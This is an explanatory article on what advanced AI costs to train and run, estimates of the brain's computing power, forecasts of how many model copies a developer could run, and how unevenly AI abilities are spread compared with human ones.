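# Whether Advanced AI Will Be Cheap to Copy and How Its Abilities Will Be Spread Across Tasks

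## The two questions and the terms they need

Each human expert takes two or three decades to raise and educate, but a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a file that anyone who has it can copy in minutes. The file holds a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to its input. If a model could do the work of an engineer, its owner could get the work of a second engineer by running another copy on more computers, without training another model.

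People who try to forecast the effects of advanced AI ask how many copies could run at once and what they would cost. They also ask which tasks those copies could do, because today's systems are much better than people at some things and much worse at others, and running more copies of a system doesn't help with a job it cannot do.

### Training, copying and running

Discussions of what AI costs often mix up three different bills.

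Training is the process that produces the weights. A developer feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. This takes weeks or months. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). They pay for training once per model, however many copies run afterwards.

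Copying a model costs almost nothing. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about two minutes. The largest models take longer, but copying them still costs very little compared with the other two expenses.

Storing a model takes only a disk, but running it requires chips that hold the weights in memory and do arithmetic with them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 140-gigabyte model's weights alone fill most of the memory of two H100s. For frontier models, Epoch AI puts the figure at a few dozen GPUs per running instance. Running a second instance at the same time takes a few dozen more, and the owner keeps paying for them as long as they run.

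If training costs F, running one copy for an hour costs r, and all the copies together work H hours, the average cost of an hour is F/H + r. With illustrative costs of $500 million for training and $2 an hour for running, the average hour costs $502 over a million hours of use and $2.50 over a billion. A huge training bill therefore adds little to the hourly cost if the model is used enough, but the running cost remains even if copying is free.

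Developers can, within limits, trade one bill against another. They can train a model for longer, or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and get the same performance for less running. They can also skimp on training and let the model reason at greater length, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Epoch AI turns this into a simple model of output, with T for the computing spent on training and I for the computing spent on running. It makes two assumptions:

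- Doubling I doubles output, since twice as many copies do twice as much work.
- A developer who divides T by some factor x can keep output the same by multiplying I by x^c, where c is a constant.

Together these make output proportional to I × T^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, a developer with twice as much computing for both training and running models gets four times the output, because it can run twice as many copies and each accomplishes twice as much. Nothing similar holds for people, because spending on training improves every copy of a model, unlike spending on an engineer's education, which improves only that engineer. The trade-off eventually breaks down, and Epoch AI notes that it typically spans only a few orders of magnitude.

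### Units for measuring AI work

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. When a chatbot answers a request for a soup recipe, the company's computers perform inference, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, explains that a language model handles all the tokens of a passage in parallel during training but generates them one at a time during inference.

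Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes. One token is about three quarters of an English word, but tokens can also represent things other than English. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a tiny language for the 15 puzzle, the game of sliding numbered tiles around a grid. It has 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and one to mark the puzzle as solved. Describing the starting board takes 16 tokens, and each move after that takes one more.

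A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Adding up a ten-item restaurant bill takes nine FLOPs. A language model with 70 billion weights takes roughly 140 billion FLOPs to produce one token, because each weight is normally used in one multiplication and one addition. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine performs each second.

Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is hardware with the same computing power as one H100 chip, which performs about a million billion FLOP/s at the numerical precision usual in AI. A data centre with 10,000 newer chips, each two and a half times as powerful, has 25,000 H100-equivalents. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, each H100-equivalent could generate about 7,000 tokens a second from the 70-billion-weight model. Real installations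 fall well short of that, partly because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory.

The last measure, the time horizon, describes a model's ability rather than its resource use. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Suppose a model succeeds at nine in ten of the programming tasks that take a skilled person ten minutes, at half of those that take an hour, and at one in ten of those that take a day. Its 50% time horizon is one hour, even though the model itself might finish an hour-long task in three minutes. A time horizon applies to the kind of task on which researchers measured it, so the same model can have a long horizon in programming and a short one in something else.

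### Uneven compared with whom?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how uneven a single system's abilities can be. OpenAI reports a score of 98% on the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 visual abilities, and Astra came first outright in 11 of them. Yet accuracy on counting the things in a picture, which children learn at about the time they start school, ranged from only 4.6% to 27.5% across models.

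Some of those pictures may well be harder than the ones in a child's counting book. An earlier paper, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), compares models with children directly, using 388 picture puzzles that draw on skills people acquire early in life. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, against 94.1% for adults, and in a pilot study it trailed six-year-olds by about 20%. The same model had scored 92.8% on a benchmark of college-level questions from 30 disciplines. Stronger models have come out since those results in January 2026, but the pattern fits an old observation called Moravec's paradox, that what adults find hard is often easy for machines, while a small child's perception and movement are hard for them.

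Better mathematical ability may not be enough to change this. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, developed with the company's model Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two groups behind the proof-checking software Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raised the possibility, still unresolved, that such ability does not extend far beyond abstract subjects, and that models which solve the hardest mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

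A capability profile is a system's performance on each kind of task, compared with human performance on the same tasks. The comparison is part of the definition. Three of the puzzle types in *BabyVision* show why:

| Puzzle type | Adults (%) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count clusters | 88.9 | 66.7 | 22.2 |
| Reconstruction | 100 | 67.9 | 32.1 |
| Connect the lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 76.3 |

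The model scores about equally well on counting clusters and on reconstruction, but it lags further behind adults on reconstruction because adults get all of those puzzles right. The raw percentages partly reflect how hard the test's makers made each set of questions, and comparing them with human scores corrects for that.

"Uneven" therefore means uneven relative to people. There is no neutral scale on which multiplying two eight-digit numbers and recognising a friend's face are equally difficult. Measured against a pocket calculator, people would be the uneven ones, superb at catching a ball and very poor at multiplying. The human yardstick is still useful for asking what work machines could take over, since people do that work now and have arranged it around their own strengths. It also matches how employers judge ability. Mitchell (2026) points out in *Jagged Intelligence* that one kind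 of skill in a person often predicts similar skills, which is not the case for AI. An interviewer who watches a candidate solve a hard problem can reasonably assume that the candidate can manage an easier one of the same sort, but an AI system has to be tested on the easier one too.

### Better and cheaper, at every task

Surveys of AI researchers use a milestone that combines cost and ability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which received 1,714 responses to its question about this milestone, defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

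The definition is very demanding. HLMI arrives only when machines can do every task both better and more cheaply than people, so its date depends on the last task to meet both conditions. One deep dip in the capability profile is enough to delay it, even if cheap copies have long since taken over most other work. A single task that machines do well but at ten times a worker's wage would also delay it.

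The price of a model's work also can't be settled before looking at the tasks. An hour of running costs about the same whatever the model is working on, but the model needs more running time for tasks that suit it poorly. A model that is cheap to use for programming can therefore be very expensive to use for visual puzzles. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave people and models 85 such puzzles, which included following a rope through a tangle and counting closed loops. Three human participants averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per puzzle. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's leading models, solved 3.5% by looking alone. When it could write and run its own image-analysis software, it solved 50.6%, at an average of 14 minutes and $7.63 per puzzle. At that rate, the puzzles a person could finish in an hour would cost more than $800, and the model would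 get about half of them wrong.

Other definitions change one condition or the other, which makes forecasts hard to compare. An older questionnaire, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), also used the name HLMI, but for a machine that could equal or outdo an ordinary person in the majority of jobs. It set no condition on cost, and a machine could meet it while falling short in many professions. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus keeps "better and more cheaply" but covers only cognitive tasks, so a machine could qualify without being able to do physical tasks such as folding a shirt. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, asks whether "human-level" AI in general must be available in a particular quantity or price range. Some definitions would include a machine that matched an expert but existed in a single copy and cost a million dollars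 an hour, even though it would have little practical effect.

Opinions about what to expect fall into roughly three camps. The first expects capable AI to be cheap and numerous from the start. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* argues that whoever has trained a highly capable model already owns enough hardware to run a huge number of copies, which some estimates put in the millions. The second expects AI to be expensive first and cheap later. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* argues that many copies of an extremely large model may have to wait until someone builds the computers to run them. The third expects cheap copies that are useful for only part of human work. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, describes researchers with a compatible view, that AI is far better than people at some tasks and far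 worse at others.

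## How much computing a human-level mind needs

The oldest way to forecast what human-level AI would cost to run is to estimate how much computing power would match the brain's, then work out when that much hardware will become affordable. This method doesn't require a theory of how intelligence works.

### From the retina to a date

A roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that do a similar job. He measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. His estimate has three steps:

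1. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. It processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much computing for its size, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second (a 1 followed by 14 zeros).

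Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction.

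The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec doubted that anyone would use such a machine to imitate one person when real people were much cheaper. He therefore looked for the year in which 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000. In 1990 that sum had bought 1 MIPS, so reaching the target would take about 27 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, that would happen in 2017. At one every 18 months, the pace of the 1980s, it would happen in 2030. He predicted that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030.

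He had also attempted this two decades earlier, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. There he put the gap between computers and nervous systems at a factor of a million, and thought engineers could close it in ten years.

### Counting signals between neurons

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a higher figure in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) by counting connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and one cent to do so around 2037. He described the estimate as conservatively high, and argued that an error of orders of magnitude would shift the dates by relatively few years because computing power per dollar was doubling quickly.

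A much more careful estimate came from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- **Mechanistic:** count the signals that pass between the brain's cells and estimate the arithmetic needed to model each one.
- **Functional:** take a part of the brain whose work software can already imitate, and scale up, as Moravec did.
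- **Limit:** divide the brain's power supply, about 20 watts, by the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. One such calculation gives a ceiling of about 2 × 10^22 operations a second.
- **Communication:** compare how much signal traffic the brain and existing computers can carry, and infer the brain's FLOP/s from the computers'. AI Impacts obtained 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s this way.

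Carlsmith relied mostly on the mechanistic method. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to one another across junctions called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he estimated that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 a second. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which a computer can represent with one addition, or one FLOP. More complicated models also cover how the signal changes over time, when the neuron fires, and how synapses change as the brain learns. Allowing up to about 100 FLOPs per spike for all this gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

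The firing rate accounts for much of the difference from Kurzweil's estimate, which allowed 200 calculations a second at every connection. Carlsmith cites an estimate that an average of just 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. An amount that is enough may still be more than the minimum. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks will do, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

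All of these figures rest on limited neuroscience. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

### The case for a lower figure

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, estimates the computing needed to run artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). By AGI he means here a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and his estimate is for about three years after people learn how to build one. He calls 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure, a very conservative upper bound, and gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of January 2023 would be enough.

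Byrnes starts from the mechanistic method but favours the low end of the range for both synapses and firing rates, and assumes one FLOP per spike. He then argues that simulating neurons is an inefficient way to reproduce what they do. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes far longer. Similarly, a programmer who understood the brain's learning methods could write them directly into software. Byrnes suggests that this might reduce the computing needed by a factor of 100, but admits that he offers no justification for the number. He adds that the brain uses some of its processing for things like smell, and that evolution has had little time to adapt it to science.

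Memory is a harder problem for the gaming computer. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, he raised this to 100 gigabytes but kept his odds the same. The graphics card he had in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a program with 100 gigabytes of knowledge would have to keep most of it in slower memory.

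In comments on the essay, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell accepted the spike count but disputed what it means for a GPU. Most pairs of neurons are not directly connected, but GPUs reach their top speed only when they multiply full grids of numbers, so if a GPU ran a brain-like network, most of its multiplications would be by zero. Cannell estimated that such hardware would need about 10^17 FLOP/s, and calculated that fetching the data from memory fast enough would take about 100 RTX 4090s.

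Byrnes replied that the program needn't copy the brain's wiring, and pointed to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. By his rough count, GPT-3 uses a tenth as many FLOPs as the brain's language areas for something like a single thought. Cannell estimated that they use about the same number. The two men also disagreed about whether the comparison was fair, given how much less text a person needs to learn a language.

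### The forecasts against today's hardware

Moravec's date has held up well. In Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview, Kurzweil said the latest point on his graph of computing power was 130 billion calculations a second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. That was for a Google computer, but consumer hardware wasn't far behind. The RTX 4090, released in 2022 at about $1,600, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Instructions, calculations and FLOPs are somewhat different units, so small differences between these figures mean little.

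Kurzweil's forecast of computing per dollar in 2023 was too high by a factor of about 150, according to his own graph. Computing per dollar will reach the forecast level seven years late if it doubles every year, and nearly fifteen years late if it doubles every two years. His 2005 book was less optimistic. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 computations a second in the early 2030s, which would take nearly ten more doublings from the 2023 level.

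Rental prices give a better idea of running cost, because they include electricity, cooling and the owner's profit. Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is about the speed of one H100, so an hour of computing at that level costs about as much as renting one H100 for an hour. Byrnes noted in 2023 that eight A100s, the H100's predecessor, rented for less than $10 an hour. Each A100 performs about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so 10^15 FLOP/s cost at most about $4 an hour.

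| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour at the 2023 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of mechanistic range | 10^13 | 0.01 | $0.04 |
| Moravec; Byrnes | 10^14 | 0.1 | $0.40 |
| Carlsmith, central judgement | 10^15 | 1 | $4 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 20 | $80 |
| Carlsmith, high end of mechanistic range; Cannell | 10^17 | 100 | $400 |

The costs in the last column are proportional to the rental price, so they halve if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. They are also calculated for chips running at full speed, which chips rarely do.

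At the central figure, an hour of brain-equivalent computing costs far less than an hour of a skilled worker's time in a rich country, but at $400 it costs more than an hour of most professionals' time. The mechanistic range therefore doesn't establish that a brain's worth of computing is cheaper than a person. Forecasts that divide the computing power of the world's chips by an estimate of the brain's have the same ten-thousandfold uncertainty.

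Although the hardware has arrived, nobody has a program that lets a 2022 gaming computer do everything its owner can. Today's models also use computing very differently from brains. A model with 70 billion weights that writes four tokens a second, about the pace of speech, performs less than 10^12 FLOP/s, under a thousandth of Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. Giving it that much computing would mostly make it write faster.

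Brains and AI differ even more in how much computing they need for learning. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computing as one year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate that the equivalent ratio might be several hundred million. Moravec's method estimates only the computing needed for the work, so it could show that a mind was affordable to run even if nobody could afford to train one.

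### What if the software is inefficient?

The main objection to brain estimates is that they constrain very little, because nobody knows how efficient the software for human-level AI will be. Moravec encountered this objection early in his career. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed the computers of the time were already fast enough. McCarthy thought the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

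Moravec blamed hardware for the slow progress, since AI researchers had only about 1 MIPS each from 1960 to 1990. In a published exchange, Moravec and Hanson (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that if the typical researcher's computer set the pace, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. The success of large language models favours Moravec over McCarthy on one point, since they need far more computing than any machine of the 1970s could supply. But they also needed new algorithms and enormous training runs, which a forecast based on the computing needed to run a brain leaves out.

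The amount of computing a task needs can depend heavily on the software, as chess shows. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Byrnes quotes, observed that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain is enough to play chess far better than any person. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS therefore reflected how its engineers had chosen to play chess, and was a poor guide to how much computing chess requires.

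Opinions about general intelligence vary even more widely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if humans could eventually fit AGI on a home computer from 1995. In early 2023 the median forecast on Metaculus was that a human-level system would still need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first one was demonstrated.

Defenders of brain estimates reply that the estimates show what is physically possible. Brains do human-level work on about 20 watts. If Carlsmith is right that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, a program that does a person's thinking could in principle run on hardware with the arithmetic speed of one H100 and enough memory. Byrnes uses this argument to dispute the claim that AGI would need impossible amounts of hardware and electricity. Even a chip that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would need only about $2 of electricity an hour. He argues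 that even if his own estimate were ten times too low, eight A100s could run the equivalent of John von Neumann for less than $10 an hour.

The reply is a good answer to people who think human-level AI must always be ruinously expensive. It is much less useful for predicting what the first such systems will cost, because developers may find a wasteful method long before an efficient one. Byrnes thinks that if his estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that researchers missed a principle that makes the brain efficient and used much more computing to make up for it. At the 2023 price, a 1,000-fold error would raise his 40 cents an hour to $400.

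## How many copies a developer could run

Forecasts of how many copies could run all use the same division:

number of copies = computing available ÷ computing each copy needs

Forecasters can base their figure for the computing each copy needs on estimates for the brain or on existing language models, whose computing per token can be calculated from the number of weights. If they use language models, they must also decide how many tokens per second count as one worker. A copy here means one stream of work, such as a single conversation or a single agent working on a task. A group of chips that holds one set of weights usually serves many streams at once.

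### From a training run to a number of copies

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run on the hardware that had trained it. He published the calculation on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out. It has four steps:

1. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Davidson assumed that it lasted 115 days, or about 10 million seconds, so the hardware performed 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
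2. OpenAI has not published the number of weights. Davidson inferred about 5 × 10^11 (500 billion) from a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, which says that a developer gets the most from a training budget by using about 20 tokens of text per weight. At two FLOPs per weight, each token takes 10^12 FLOP.
3. Dividing 3 × 10^18 by 10^12 gives 3 million tokens a second.
4. Davidson allowed each copy ten tokens a second, a deliberately high figure for everything a person writes, thinks and says. That gives 300,000 copies.

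The same steps work for any model. Let N be the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, T the length of training in seconds and r the tokens per second that each copy produces. Predicting a token takes about 2N FLOPs. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about another 4N, so training takes 6ND FLOPs in total and the hardware performs 6ND/T FLOP/s. Each running copy needs 2N × r FLOP/s. Therefore:

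copies = (6ND / T) ÷ (2N × r) = 3D / (T × r)

The number of copies depends on how quickly the hardware processed the training text, not on how many weights the model has. A model ten times as large needs hardware ten times as fast to train on the same text in the same time, and that hardware can then run as many copies of the larger model as the original hardware could run of the smaller one. On Davidson's figures, GPT-4 was trained on 10^13 tokens at about a million a second. The same chips can produce tokens three times as fast as they can train on them, which again gives 3 million tokens a second, or 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

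Davidson extended the estimate by supposing that GPT-5 would have ten times the weights and training data of GPT-4, and that GPT-6 would increase both tenfold again. If training takes equally long each time, the formula gives 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, with all of the growth coming from the extra data. But Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-5 that OpenAI released uses only 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, fewer than Davidson inferred for GPT-4.

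### Memory and speed

The formula assumes chips do as much useful arithmetic when they run a model as when they train one. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 40% of the chips' top speed, while Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for the chips that run OpenAI's models. Correcting for this difference leaves between one-eighth and all of the original count.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* avoids the problem by starting from the output of a real chip. According to the paper, one H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens a second from Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta trained on about 24,000 GPUs. That is less than a third of what the chip's arithmetic speed alone would allow. At 40 tokens a second per copy, the 24,000 GPUs could still run about 1.2 million copies.

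Meta was also training a Llama model with 400 billion weights at the time. If output per chip falls in proportion to model size, the same 24,000 GPUs could run only about 210,000 copies of the larger model. A developer can run as many copies of a larger model as of a smaller one only if it builds a proportionally larger cluster to train it.

Memory also limits how many copies a developer can run. Each copy needs some memory on top of the weights, because the chips store intermediate results for all the text the copy has in view. The chips must also fetch the weights and those stored results every time they generate a token. They can fetch the weights once for many copies by generating the next token for all of them together, but each copy then gets its tokens more slowly.

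Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, works through this trade-off for 1,000 chips of a kind that a leading company might design for itself by 2027. Each would have 17.8 terabytes of memory and could read 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion weights, at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. Dean sets aside another 1.8 and leaves 11 for the copies' stored results, which is enough for 440 copies per chip. Generating one token for each of them means reading 16 terabytes, so every copy gets 45 tokens a second. If the company instead spreads each set of weights over ten chips and serves only ten copies from it, the copies run 30 times as fast:

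| Use of the 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as fit | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| A few fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The fast arrangement produces about a fifteenth as much text in total, but a company might still choose it for work in which each step depends on the last.

Dean expects the leading company to run 300,000 copies on AI research in early 2027, each at 230 tokens a second. By the end of the year he expects 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, partly because the company will have compressed the model's abilities into 2 trillion weights. Using Davidson's figure of ten tokens a second per person, the later number is equivalent to 26 million people. Dean's summary gives a higher figure of about a million copies, each producing 500 words a second. In both versions the copies use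 only 6% of the company's computing power. These figures depend more on the very rapid AI progress described in the scenario than on his forecasts of chip production.

### Forecasts for human-level systems

Other forecasters skip the details of memory and ask how many copies of the first human-level system its developer could run. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that the computing power used to create the system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

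Karnofsky counts the total computing used in training, whereas Davidson counts copies running at the same moment. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimated, running 300 million of them for a year takes about 10^31 FLOP. That is about 300,000 times what Davidson assumed for training GPT-4. The computing power each copy needs is fixed in advance here, so the number of copies depends on the size of the training run. Karnofsky's number is large because he expected training the first human-level system to take an enormous amount of computing.

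In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, predicted perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, which would soon become ten times as fast. He assumed that future models would cost no more per token than current ones, because OpenAI's prices had not risen between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He also assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's figure. Changing only that figure in Davidson's calculation would raise the result from 300,000 copies of GPT-4 to 1.8 million.

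Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it by about 2027, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". At those speeds, the copies would be equivalent to tens of millions to hundreds of millions of people, or more. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper similarly expect that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce by 100,000. A company of 1,000 people would gain the equivalent of 100 million.

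In 2024 participants in a course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, compared several methods side by side. They took the largest training run they thought feasible before 2030, 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and spread it over 100 days, which gives hardware that performs 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. They used several speeds of human reading and typing, but with Davidson's ten tokens a second their first four methods give these results for 2030:

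| Method | Assumption | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | FLOPs per token grow in step with training FLOPs, from GPT-3's level | 10,000 |
| Flat cost | A token takes no more computing than with GPT-4 | 9 billion |
| Brain | Each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s | 23 million |
| Chips | 100 million H100-equivalents run a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 26 million |

The participants found the fixed-ratio method the least convincing of the four because it assumes that a human-level system would train on no more text than GPT-3 did. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOPs and running it takes 2N per token, so the ratio is always 3D. Holding that ratio at GPT-3's level fixes D at about 300 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 50 times as many tokens.

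The flat-cost method errs in the opposite direction, overestimating the number of copies, if human-level ability takes a much larger model. It multiplies ChatGPT's 2024 traffic, which the participants put at 9 million tokens a second, by the growth in training computing, a factor of nearly 10,000. This assumes that each token will take no more computing than it did in 2024.

The fifth method adjusts the other four for how much a model accomplishes per token. A model that needs 1,000 tokens to make the progress a person makes with one has a capability per token of 0.001, so the brain method's 23 million copies would equal 23,000 human workers. (The participants' printed formula divides the number of copies by this figure, but it should multiply, because dividing would give weaker models larger workforces.) Longer reasoning on the same task therefore reduces the number of human-equivalent workers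 as well as costing more.

The participants' estimates, averaged over all the years they considered, came to 2.8 billion copies. Without the ten highest and ten lowest estimates, the average fell to 61 million. They thought the true number would probably lie between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, most likely towards the top of that range. They also suggested multiplying by three because computers can work all day and people work about eight hours, and by two if the developer stops training new models and uses the hardware to run more copies.

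### How many tokens make a day's work?

In October 2025, Epoch AI made a similar estimate for GPT-5, a system already in use, of how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could deploy on the tasks the model can do.

The first half of the calculation is the number of tokens that OpenAI's models generate in a day. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP a day after allowing for idle capacity. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so that compute could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from ChatGPT's traffic. About 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers who use the model through their own software, comes to 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

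The other half is how many tokens a person gets through in a working day, and here the answer depends heavily on the method:

- **Speed of thought.** People think at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that makes roughly 240,000 tokens, and 19 trillion divided by 240,000 is about 80 million workers.
- **Work done.** METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, times people on software tasks and sets models the same ones. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A day's work then takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives between 24 million and 2.4 million workers.

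Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It did not rely on METR's tasks alone because the number of tokens needed varies widely by type of work. For example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would need to think the job through.

Comparing AIs with people by the work they finish is more informative than comparing them by speed of thought. If a person thinks at Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, day and night, OpenAI's models were already matching the thinking of about 130 million people in 2025. The economy did not look as if it had gained 130 million workers. Much of the models' text was reasoning that a person would have skipped, or answers to questions that nobody would have paid a person to answer.

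Epoch AI also compared its result of 7 million with a brain-based estimate. Dividing 10^25 FLOP a day by 10^15 FLOP/s gives about 116,000 brains running continuously, roughly 60 times fewer. Epoch AI describes the gap as 500-fold, but that doesn't match its own figures. If each brain works only eight hours a day, the same computing power could run about 350,000 of them, which is 20 times fewer than 7 million. Either difference is well within the uncertainty about how much computing a brain does.

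Seven million copies would be more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, but a tiny share of the global workforce. The number matters more if a company puts most of its copies to work on AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together employ about 10,000 people, many of whom are not researchers.

### Checking the numbers against chips and agents

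Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has since provided better evidence about the hardware. It estimates that OpenAI used 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) at the end of 2025. If growth was steady, OpenAI passed about 1.2 million in September 2025. The estimate of 7 million workers assumed 1.1 million at about that time, which is close to the newer figure.

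The new estimate relies on OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips by assuming that OpenAI rents the same mix of Nvidia models that Nvidia sells. It reaches almost the same answer, 1.64 million, from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. Both figures probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might raise the total by up to a quarter.

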